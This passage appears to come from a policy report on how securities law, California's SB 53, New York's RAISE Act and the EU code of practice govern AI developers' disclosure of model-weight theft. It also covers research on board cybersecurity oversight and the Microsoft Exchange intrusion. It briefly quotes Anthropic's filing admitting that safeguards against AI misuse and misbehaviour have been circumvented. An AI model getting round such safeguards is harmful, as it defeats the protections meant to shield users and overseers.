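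Most of these rules penalise false statements and missing reports rather than weak security. A board can comply with nearly all of them and still accept the threat from states, as long as the company doesn't overstate its security.

### Listed companies

The SEC adopted its current cybersecurity rules in July 2023. They apply to companies that file regular public reports, including Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Foreign companies listed in the United States have parallel duties, as SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) explains. OpenAI has not listed its shares, so the rules don't apply to it.

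Each year, a listed company must describe its processes, "if any", for managing material cyber risks. It must also describe how its board oversees those risks, including which committee, if any, is responsible and how information reaches the directors. And it must state whether cyber threats are reasonably likely to have a material effect on its strategy or finances. The rules set no minimum level of security, so a company with no process can comply by saying that it has none. Anthropic's first annual report under these rules is due in early 2027.

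A listed company must also report a material incident, meaning one that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The company must decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay". If it is, the company has four business days from that decision to describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effects. It may leave out technical details that would hamper its response.

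The materiality test protects investors directly and everyone else only indirectly. Suppose a state copies a two-year-old model that the developer no longer sells but that can still help plan cyberattacks. The theft could hurt many people while costing shareholders very little. Unless the company expected lawsuits or lost customers, it could argue that it had nothing to report. That would be much harder to argue if the state had stolen its best model.

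The US Attorney General can delay a report that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last up to 30 days, then another 30, and in extraordinary national-security cases 60 more. After those 120 days, the company needs the SEC's permission to delay further. In 2024, the Justice Department twice approved a delay for AT&T after hackers stole call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Attorney General might well approve a delay in reporting stolen weights, particularly if investigators were still watching the thief.

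In January 2024, Microsoft, a listed company, disclosed that hackers it linked to the Russian state had read the emails of some senior leaders and security staff. In March, it added that the hackers had used what they found to get into some of its source code. Microsoft filed the first report before it had decided whether the incident was material. That May, an SEC official asked companies to use a different heading for incidents whose materiality they had not yet determined, so that investors could recognise the material ones.

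In April 2026, five banking and securities trade associations asked the SEC to rescind both the annual and the incident requirements, or else to narrow them and protect companies from liability for forward-looking statements about cybersecurity, according to freewritings.law. The SEC has been cutting other requirements. Its *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), published in November, would simplify what companies disclose about executives' pay. But the SEC does not appear to have proposed any change to the cybersecurity rules by early December.

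### SEC v. SolarWinds

The SEC's best-known cybersecurity case began before the 2023 rules took effect and relied on older law against misleading investors. In October 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, over what they had said before and after the Russian attack disclosed in 2020.

SolarWinds had published a Security Statement on its website, mainly for customers, claiming to enforce strong passwords, limit employees' access to what they needed and follow a recognised security framework. According to the SEC, staff knew that much of this was untrue. In 2018, the year SolarWinds returned to the stock market, Brown wrote in a presentation that the state of the company's security left its critical assets "very vulnerable".

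In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claim over the Security Statement continue. He found that the SEC had plausibly alleged that the statement's claims about passwords and access were false and that Brown knew it. The statement could support a fraud claim even though SolarWinds wrote it for customers, because investors could read it too.

Engelmayer rejected the SEC's challenge to SolarWinds's risk factors, the warnings a company gives investors about what could go wrong. The company had warned in general terms that hackers, including states, might break in and do serious damage, which he considered enough. He also rejected the argument that weak passwords violated a law on "internal accounting controls", because that law concerns financial accounting. If he had accepted that argument, the SEC could have used the law to set minimum security standards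 for listed companies.

The parties told the court in July 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle. On 20 November, the SEC instead dropped the remaining claims permanently, and neither SolarWinds nor Brown paid a penalty. The SEC said its decision was an exercise of discretion and did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. No court decided whether the Security Statement was fraudulent.

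The surviving claim depended on a gap between what the company told the public and what its staff knew. A board that accepts the threat from states can create the same gap if the company's website promises "industry-leading protection against all threats" while the security team tells directors it cannot stop an intelligence service. Correcting the website would close the gap much faster than improving the company's security.

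The same reasoning applies to claims about less capable attackers. Anthropic has said its ASL-3 standard leaves it "highly protected" against criminals and corporate spies, but the outside reviews reported in December 2026 cast some doubt on that. A disputed rating alone would not make the description misleading, but internal documents supporting the reviewers' findings would be much stronger evidence that it was misleading.

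A warning can also mislead if it presents something that has already happened as a possibility. In October 2024, the IT company Unisys paid $4 million to settle SEC charges that it had called cyber risks hypothetical when it knew of two break-ins connected with the SolarWinds attack. Google found a flaw in its social network Google+ that exposed users' data, but its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. Alphabet settled the resulting shareholder suit for $350 million in 2024.

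A developer that discovers its weights have been stolen but keeps warning investors that they "could" be stolen would be doing what the SEC accused Unisys of doing. The SEC may now be less willing to bring such cases, but shareholders can still sue.

### What Anthropic told investors

The prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, contains more than 90 pages of risk factors. These make up about a third of the document, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the filing describes model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft.

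The prospectus also discloses that Anthropic postponed the main training of a new model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against the theft of weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The company warned that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue. The delay is evidence against the claim that pausing for security is too commercially damaging for a developer, since Anthropic did so shortly before the largest initial public offering on record.

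On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the latest model, to improve its security and alignment. He said that no specific incident had caused the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It is unclear whether he meant a new delay or an extension of the earlier one.

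Investors learn from these disclosures that states want the weights and that the company spends time protecting them. More importantly, Anthropic's August Risk Report identifies which attackers the protections would not stop. A shareholder who wants to know what the board has accepted should read the safety report along with the prospectus.

A prospectus lists dangers to the value of the shares, while a safety report covers harm to the world. The theft of a model therefore matters in a prospectus mainly because it could reduce the company's sales or lead regulators to act against it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger from AI and how much the company is willing to pay for safety, so that Anthropic sounds like a normal company.

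In its filing, Anthropic disclosed past failures as facts, not as hypothetical risks. It said that safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Zhou reports that the company also admitted that some of its export-control measures have failed and that outsiders have got round them. These admissions don't concern stolen weights, but they show that a company can disclose a weakness without explaining how to exploit it.

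Directors have a personal reason to read such passages carefully. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers in a public offering can sue them if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission. The buyers don't have to prove intent to deceive, but directors have a defence if they investigated reasonably. Directors may therefore face more legal risk from how the company describes an accepted threat than from accepting it. They also can't rely on the regulator to find mistakes. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not ruled on its accuracy or adequacy.

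### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers, publicly traded or not, that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights against unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders or outsiders. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

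SB 53 makes a company's own security promises enforceable, but it does not specify which attackers the protections must stop. A board could approve a framework that plainly excluded foreign intelligence services and still comply. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, so a change to its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't automatically change what California can enforce.

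It can be hard to tell whether a company has kept such a promise. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that were also highly autonomous. Boards that approve vague frameworks should expect similar arguments about security.

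SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about following their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. California's attorney general could therefore sue an AI developer that published something like SolarWinds' Security Statement, even if the developer had no shareholders to mislead.

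The duty to report incidents is narrow. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Under this definition, a developer would not have to report that a government had stolen its model and used it for espionage, if nobody was killed or injured.

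Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries may reveal more about unreleased models than anything the developers publish.

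The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. For a company that raised $81 billion from its stock offering, the fine matters less than the bad publicity. The law may affect boards more through its whistleblower protections. Large developers must let employees who work on these risks report concerns anonymously, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. A director would then struggle to claim ignorance of a weakness that staff had reported.

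### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law. Developers above the same $500 million revenue threshold must publish and follow a safety framework, and they may make redactions similar to those California allows. They must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

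The version the legislature originally passed was much closer to a minimum standard. It would have required protections that appropriately reduced the risk of unauthorised access leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors", and prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would also have had to report any theft of weights that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt yet.

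The amendments to New York's law removed the ban on deployment and brought the reporting rules close to California's. New York, like California, therefore probably doesn't require developers to report a theft that hasn't injured anyone, in which case its shorter deadline doesn't apply.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure behind them. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet the requirement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, so it has to demonstrate compliance another way.

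Under the code's security commitment, a developer must set a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers it intends to stop. These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and the developer must consider its models' current and likely future capabilities. The code doesn't expressly name states, but a developer that has told investors to expect state-sponsored theft, as Anthropic has, would struggle to argue that states are not "expected threat actors".

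The code comes closer than the American rules to setting a minimum standard for security. A developer must protect against insiders and against outsiders who don't work for a state, regardless of what its board prefers. It must encrypt stored weights, keep a record of every device that holds them, limit and monitor access, screen staff who could reach them and commission independent security reviews, unless other measures achieve the same result. Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 seems at odds with the insider requirement, although the code doesn't specify how skilled an insider the developer must stop.

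An earlier draft was stricter and set RAND's SL3 as the lowest acceptable goal. The final text does not specify a RAND level. It requires the remaining risk from theft to be "acceptable" but lets the developer define the term, subject to the regulator's scrutiny. The security commitment also exempts models less capable than one the public can already download, since stealing them would add little to anyone's abilities.

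Developers send their full framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. They have to publish summaries only if these are needed to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove details that would weaken their security. The public might therefore not know that a developer's security goal excludes state attackers, even if the AI Office does.

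The code also covers thefts that American state laws miss. A developer that has signed it must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including the theft of weights, to the AI Office within five days of learning of it. The AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by the harm it causes, so a developer that hasn't signed the code may not have to report a theft until it causes harm.

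Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $900 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation. The code is voluntary and carries no fines, but a company that signs it and then ignores the security commitment would struggle to persuade the Commission that its protection was adequate.

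### Federal law

Congress does not appear to have passed a law on AI developers' security by early December 2026. In his 30 November essay, Amodei was still suggesting provisions for one, such as compulsory government tests and a way to block the training of models whose security has not kept pace with their abilities. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, but only Congress or the courts can set those laws aside.

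A 2022 federal law may eventually require AI developers to report cyber incidents. In it, Congress ordered the cybersecurity agency CISA to write rules requiring critical-infrastructure companies to report substantial incidents within 72 hours. CISA's 2024 draft covered large companies in the information technology sector, which would probably include the leading AI developers. Companies would have to report incidents even if no one was injured, and the reports would be confidential. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rules.

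Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, a June 2026 legislative proposal, would close the largest gap in the state laws. Developers would have to report any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights to a federal agency within 15 days, whether or not it had hurt anyone. The agency would share the reports with other federal bodies and the national laboratories, but they would be exempt from public-records laws. The proposal would also require developers to certify each year that they had followed their published framework, and would set fines that rise with worldwide revenue (Anthropic, 2026).

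### The break-in OpenAI kept quiet

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. OpenAI's executives told staff at a meeting that April and informed the board, but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and seemed to be a private individual with no links to a foreign government. The public learned of the break-in more than a year later, from the New York Times article *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (2024). After the break-in, Leopold Aschenbrenner sent directors his memo on the company's weak protection against foreign theft.

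Most current rules would still let OpenAI keep such a break-in secret. The table compares that break-in with a worse case, in which a developer discovers that a state has copied its best model but knows of no injuries.

| Rule | A repeat of the 2023 break-in | A state copies the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SEC rules, if the company were listed | Public report only if the company finds it material | Public report very likely, perhaps after a national-security delay |
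| SB 53 | No report | No report unless someone dies or is injured |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Probably no report | Probably no report unless someone is hurt |
| EU code of practice | Unclear, since the hacker took design details and not a model | Confidential report within five days |
| Anthropic's federal proposal | No report | Confidential report within 15 days |

The first column is almost empty because legislators focused the AI laws on model weights and physical harm. Yet stolen know-how can help a rival build many models. Only the SEC's rules treat know-how like any other valuable information, and they don't cover the company that suffered this theft. Anthropic's proposal would at least require developers to test how well they protect "algorithmic secrets" and tell the agency the kinds of weaknesses they found.

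OpenAI could not legally have lied about the incident to its private investors, because the federal ban on securities fraud also covers private share sales. But a company can often stay silent, as long as its silence doesn't make its other statements misleading.

OpenAI's board knew about the break-in, so it could have demanded better protection without any disclosure rule. But outsiders could have checked the company's conclusion that the hacker was a private individual. Intelligence services often work through people with no obvious connection to them, and the FBI is much better able than a young company to recognise such connections. A confidential report to the FBI would have provided that check without public disclosure.

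### Does disclosure help attackers?

Groups that want to scrap the SEC's rules argue that public reports help hackers. The community bankers' association ICBA (2026) warned in April that published operational details can serve as a roadmap for attackers. Judge Engelmayer similarly observed in the SolarWinds case that a very specific warning could give hackers information to exploit. Criminals have also used the rules as a threat. In November 2023, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to report the attack.

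The danger of disclosure depends on what the company publishes. A list of unrepaired weaknesses would help almost any attacker. A report on an ongoing break-in could lead the intruder to hide better or destroy evidence. Both are good reasons for secrecy, and the rules already allow redactions and delays to address them.

The objection that disclosure helps attackers is much weaker against a general statement of which attackers a company cannot stop. Anthropic has published such a statement. A capable intelligence service would learn little from it, because the service can test a company's defences itself. The statement is more useful to customers, legislators and shareholders, who cannot run such tests. It might encourage a less capable state to attack, but a company worried about that could still tell the government privately which attackers it cannot stop.

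Confidential reporting carries its own risk, because an agency that holds information about many developers' weaknesses becomes a valuable target. In January 2024, hackers broke into the CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken the data but warned the plants that the hackers might have seen it. Regulators should therefore collect only what they will use, and developers could let officials read the most sensitive documents on company premises.

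Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is hiding weaknesses from attackers or from its critics. Under Anthropic's proposal, an independent evaluator would read the complete risk report and publish an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate. Amodei wants evaluators inside AI companies to have "employee-like access", according to Ortutay. That would let them check whether a control works, which the reviewers behind the December 2026 ratings reportedly could not do at Anthropic. It would also increase the number of people who could steal from the company, so Anthropic would require evaluators with sensitive access to meet security standards themselves.

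Anthropic sensibly suggests that a reader of the redacted version should reach much the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who has seen everything. Its August report meets this test for the attackers it leaves out of scope, because it names them. It does less well for the attackers the company claims to stop, because the redactions hide how serious the caveats on its controls are.

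## Does board oversight make companies more secure?

Board oversight probably helps companies prevent some ordinary break-ins, but researchers disagree about how much, and they have barely studied whether it helps against intelligence services. Courts and regulators mostly look at whether a board has a system for overseeing cyber risk, but a company can have such a system without being any safer. The best evidence about state attackers comes from a single case, in which Chinese hackers read American officials' email after Microsoft left avoidable weaknesses in place.

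### Committees and reported breaches

An early study, *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker, Smith and Young, 2016), examined breaches that companies reported between 2005 and 2014. Companies whose boards had a technology committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year than companies without one. This seemed to show that oversight made companies less secure, but the difference came mainly from recently formed committees and from attacks by outsiders, and it shrank as committees became established. When outsiders broke in, share prices fell less at companies that had a committee.

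Kamiya, Kim and colleagues (2020) reached a more encouraging result in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, published in the Journal of Financial Economics in 2021. They studied 307 attacks in which outsiders stole personal information from 224 listed American companies between 2005 and 2017. Such attacks hit about 0.47% of companies each year. After allowing for size, industry and other differences, they found that companies with a risk committee on the board were less likely to be victims. For a company at the average rate, their estimate corresponds to a fall from 0.47% a year to about 0.13%.

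That is a large difference, but it appears only after the adjustments. In the raw figures, the victims were more likely than other companies to have a risk committee, largely because of financial companies. The measure is also crude, because it counts a committee only if its name includes the word "risk". eBay gives the job to its audit committee, so by this measure it would have no risk committee.

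In a second test, the researchers checked companies' filings for whether the board or one of its committees explicitly monitored risk. Share prices fell by an average of 0.8% in the three days around the news of an attack. The shares of companies whose boards monitored risk did about 4 percentage points better than those of other companies, a difference worth about $2.35 billion to the average company in the sample. This estimate is based on 149 attacks and meets only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance.

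### Does an expert on the board help?

*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, an anonymous conference draft from about 2025, covers 3,811 listed American companies from 2010 to 2021 and counts directors with a degree in an IT subject. When their share of the board was one percentage point higher, companies had 6% fewer phishing breaches, 5.5% fewer breaches through badly configured systems and 7.5% fewer cases of unauthorised access. There was no clear difference in malware attacks or the total number of breaches. The draft's explanation is that these directors improve employees' habits more than the company's technical defences.

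These percentages imply an implausibly large effect. One expert on a board of ten raises the share of experts by ten percentage points, which would mean 60% fewer phishing breaches and 75% fewer cases of unauthorised access. Hardly any boards in the sample had such a director, so a few unusual companies could account for the result.

Two other studies suggest that the chief executive's knowledge matters too. *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* found that companies whose chief executives had IT expertise reported fewer breaches between 2005 and 2017. *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise* (Li, Krause and Withers, 2026) studied Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018. It found that a chief executive who had worked in IT, and directors who linked the company to technology firms, reduced the likelihood of a breach more at larger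 companies than at smaller ones. The two also reinforced each other, perhaps because directors' warnings are more effective when the chief executive understands them.

### Why the numbers are hard to trust

All these studies share two problems. The first is that companies often add oversight because they were attacked. Kamiya and colleagues compared victims that had lost financial information with similar companies that had not been attacked. After the attack, the victims' boards became 19 percentage points more likely to monitor risk. The American Accounting Association's *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance* summarises similar research, which found that companies with past breaches are more likely to have their audit committees oversee IT. A researcher who simply compares companies will therefore find many oversight committees at the companies with the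 worst security records.

*Board technology expertise and data breaches*, a doctoral dissertation by Frank, covers 1,080 breaches between 2004 and 2021 in a sample of 70,606 company-years. Its results depend on how companies are compared. In a simple comparison, most forms of oversight were associated with more breaches. When Frank compared each company with itself over time, cybersecurity committees were associated with significantly fewer. This second method removes lasting differences between companies, such as their industry, but it can still mislead, because a company that forms a committee after an unusually bad year would probably have a better year next time anyway.

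The other problem is that researchers can count only the breaches that companies notice and report. Suppose a company suffers ten break-ins a year and notices four. Its board then starts to take security seriously, break-ins fall to five, and a stronger security team notices four. The company has halved its break-ins, but its reports show no change. For the same reason, a board that judges its security chief by the number of reported incidents may punish the chief for getting better at finding them.

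Both problems make oversight look less useful than it is. But the results could also overstate its value, because well-run companies may have both attentive boards and good security without one causing the other. The results are therefore a reason to think oversight can help, but a developer cannot use them to estimate how much safer a new committee would make its model weights.

### What the studies reveal about states

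None of these studies reports a separate result for attacks by governments. Kamiya and colleagues counted only attacks in which outsiders took personal information, because American state laws require companies to disclose those. Their data would not include a foreign intelligence service that copied a model but took no personal information, or an employee who stole the weights. The most skilful attacks are probably missing too, as they are from any count of known attacks.

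Still, phishing, badly configured systems and stolen logins are useful to spies as well as criminals. If an attentive board gets a company to fix these weaknesses, a state has to use a more expensive method or a more valuable agent. This is a reasonable inference from research on ordinary breaches, but it doesn't extend to methods of theft that RAND thinks only states can use.

### How a state got into Microsoft's email service

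In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government broke into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations that used Microsoft's email service. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the American ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) traces the break-in to Microsoft's priorities. The review board, a panel of government officials and private-sector experts, investigated major cyber incidents for the US government. For this review, it interviewed 20 organisations, and Microsoft cooperated fully.

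When someone logs in to an online service, the service issues a digital pass signed with a secret key. The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so they could issue passes to themselves. Microsoft had meant to retire that key in March 2021, but it stopped replacing keys by hand that year, after a large outage, and had not finished the automatic system to do it. A separate flaw let a key meant for consumer accounts open the accounts of companies and government departments.

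The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, using a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid extra. Microsoft then investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft of the key, including an insider and a quantum computer, but when the review ended it still didn't know how or when the hackers had got it. In September 2023, the company published a likely explanation. It soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation, but did not correct it until March 2024, after repeated questions from the panel.

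The panel concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It found that other large cloud providers had protections Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, had redesigned its login systems after a 2009 attack that security researchers link to the same Chinese group. The comparison relies partly on what competitors told the panel about themselves, but Microsoft's mistakes are clear without it.

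The case weakens the argument that a company can't be expected to stop a state. The attackers worked for a capable government, yet protections that others in the industry already used could have blocked or exposed them. The case also shows how a company can accept a state-level threat through what looks like an engineering decision. To keep its service running, Microsoft stopped replacing keys, which left the old key valid for anyone who could steal it.

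### What the panel recommended

The panel's first recommendation was that Microsoft's chief executive and directors deal with the company's security culture themselves. They should publish a plan for fundamental reforms, with dates, and hold leaders at every level accountable for carrying it out. The panel also wanted management to consider delaying new cloud features until security had substantially improved, so that the two would not compete for the same engineers. As a precedent, it quoted Bill Gates, who told Microsoft's staff in 2002 to put fixing security ahead of adding features when they had to choose.

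Other recommendations were that every cloud provider stop charging extra for essential security logs, correct false statements promptly and tell the government about any suspected state attack on its systems, even when no law requires it. AI developers could adopt this reporting practice now.

### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft had already announced a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. It expanded the programme in May 2024, a month after the government released the review, and chief executive Satya Nadella told employees to put security first when it conflicted with another priority. In September, Microsoft reported that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on the programme. It had also moved the signing keys for its main login systems into protected hardware that replaces them automatically, which addressed one of the failures behind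 the 2023 intrusion. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, panel member Joyce (2024) credits the company with "significant effort" to replace outdated technology and improve basic security.

The board also changed how it paid executives. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that one-third of the individual-performance part of senior leaders' bonuses would depend on their cybersecurity work. Nadella asked the board to reduce his own cash bonus for the year, and it paid him $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. But his total pay rose by 63%, to $79.1 million, because most of it was in shares. An executive who earns that much from a rising share price may not worry much about losing the part of a bonus that depends on security.

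Microsoft's response resembles the wider pattern that Kamiya and colleagues found. After attacks that exposed financial information, bonuses fell by 5 percentage points as a share of chief executives' pay, while their total pay did not clearly change. Boards also replaced some stock options with restricted stock, which gives executives less reason to take risks.

### What later intrusions suggest

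In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that Russian hackers had broken into its executives' email. The panel saw this as further evidence of weak governance. However, the intrusion is not a fair test of Microsoft's reform programme, because the hackers got in during November 2023, the same month the company announced the programme.

In July 2025, Chinese groups, at least two of them linked to the state, exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft's fix, released earlier that month, was incomplete. The attackers broke into hundreds of organisations, including the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons. They attacked servers that customers ran themselves, so the episode is better evidence about the quality of Microsoft's products than about the protection of its own network.

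That September, a Dutch researcher made public another flaw, which was closer to the failure of 2023. Microsoft's login system accepted certain passes without properly checking which organisation they came from, so an attacker could have taken control of almost any customer's accounts. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days of hearing about it and found no sign that anyone had exploited it. The quick repair is encouraging, but nearly two years into the programme the login system still had a flaw this serious, and an outsider found it.

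Nobody can say how many intrusions Microsoft would have suffered without the reforms. The panel can't check, because the US government dismissed its members in January 2025. The public record supports, at most, the claim that pressure from the top brought money, staff and some specific repairs, while serious flaws kept appearing in old systems.

An AI developer has less opportunity to learn this way. Microsoft made the stolen key useless by canceling it within days of discovering the forgery. A developer can't cancel a copied model, so its board has to pay attention before the theft.

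### What directors receive

The accounting firm EY (2024) examined the filings of Fortune 100 companies and found that 81% assigned cybersecurity oversight to the board's audit committee. The head of security informed the board at 70% of the companies.

Lowry, Vance and Vance (2026) interviewed 20 directors, 11 executives responsible for security and 7 consultants who advise boards for *Inexpert Supervision*, the most detailed academic account of what happens next. Security chiefs reported to these boards yearly, quarterly or, in some cases, every two months. Boards also received reports from outside consultants, as well as training that often came from the security chief they were supposed to be overseeing. One security chief gave the board a list of questions to ask.

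Directors can receive regular reports and still learn very little from them. One director with a background in security described briefings that were either too general to be useful or too technical for the board to follow, with one or two routine questions at the end. Other interviewees said directors without such a background tended to ask broad questions, such as "How are we doing?", or to ask about a recent attack in the news. These directors could find a good first question online, but they struggled to judge the answer and follow up.

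Security chiefs may also hold back bad news. Lowry and colleagues asked another 33 chiefs what share of their peers filter reports to make themselves or their bosses look better, and the median answer was 40%. That is a guess about other people's behaviour, but directors should take it seriously because the people guessing write such reports themselves. Most of the directors without security expertise thought filtering was unlikely.

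Directors have become fairly confident in their understanding of cybersecurity. In a survey of 577 American directors published in 2021, which Lowry and colleagues cite, cybersecurity came last of the 19 areas in which directors rated their boards' effectiveness. In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey*, 73% of about 160 respondents said their own understanding was strong enough for effective oversight, and 75% said the same of their board as a whole. Only 27% thought their board would benefit from recruiting a cybersecurity expert. NACD is an association of directors that also trains them, and its survey relied on self-assessment.

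The interviews give reason to doubt those grades. All five directors with security expertise, and 12 of the 13 executives and consultants who gave a view, said such expertise substantially affected the questions directors asked. Only 3 of 13 other directors agreed. Experts have an interest in saying that expertise matters, and the researchers did not measure whether the experts' companies suffered fewer breaches. But directors who don't know a subject would also struggle to notice what they have missed.

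The number of boards with a cybersecurity expert is hard to estimate because companies define "expert" so differently. EY found that 71% of Fortune 100 companies mentioned cybersecurity in at least one director's biography. Lowry and colleagues found that only 14.7% of 1,000 American companies of more varied size disclosed relevant skills or experience on their boards. In a study reported by Harvard Business Review (2026), only one of 239 directors on the committees that oversee cybersecurity at 62 companies had formal education in the subject.

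AI developers' boards include people who understand AI far better than most directors do, but people who know how to train a model may not know how a spy would steal it. One director in the interviews, who did have a security background, asked for an independent review of the company's defences. When the other directors asked what the worry was, the director replied that there was no way to know without a review. The company's security chief later said that the review would not have happened without the director's intervention, and called it one of the better things that had happened to the team.

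## How should a board record and review its decision?

A board that accepts a state-level threat should put its decision in writing. The decision should cover one model for a few months, and the work should stop if nobody renews it. A developer can take most of this method from banks and government agencies, which have used written risk limits for years.

Few AI developers seem to work this way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that outsiders know far less about how companies decide to use a model internally than about how they decide to release one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 developers, and nine got 10% or less for board oversight. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90%, and Anthropic scored 25%. Some boards may do more than their companies publish.

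### A procedure built from existing standards

Three sets of guidance cover most of what a board has to do. The first is from NIST, the US standards institute. Version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework includes a "Govern" function for senior leaders, and *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) explains how to connect that work with the management of a company's other risks. The second is *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), which the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, wrote mainly for large banks. The third is the UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* (2025), a short list of actions for directors.

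Together with research on AI developers, they suggest this procedure:

1. The directors write down their risk appetite. NIST's Govern function also calls for the tolerances and assumptions behind it, and the Financial Stability Board wants the reasons for taking or avoiding each kind of risk.
2. Managers turn the appetite into limits that somebody can measure. Campos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, pair each limit with an indicator, a signal that stands in for the risk. One indicator might be the number of people who can reach the weights, with a limit of 30.
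3. The security team and outside experts estimate the threat as a range and add a safety margin. The EU's code of practice requires a margin for flawed tests, later gains in a model's abilities and protections that fail. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave it out.
4. The directors compare the estimate with the limit and decide whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept the risk.
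5. They vote. Some banks' boards merely "note" a statement that managers have approved. According to the Financial Stability Board, boards that approve it themselves tend to understand it better, and supervisors should check the minutes for rubber-stamping.
6. An independent assessor checks whether the limits work and whether managers report breaches.
7. The directors review the decision. The UK code calls for formal reports at least every quarter and a rehearsal of the incident plan at least once a year.

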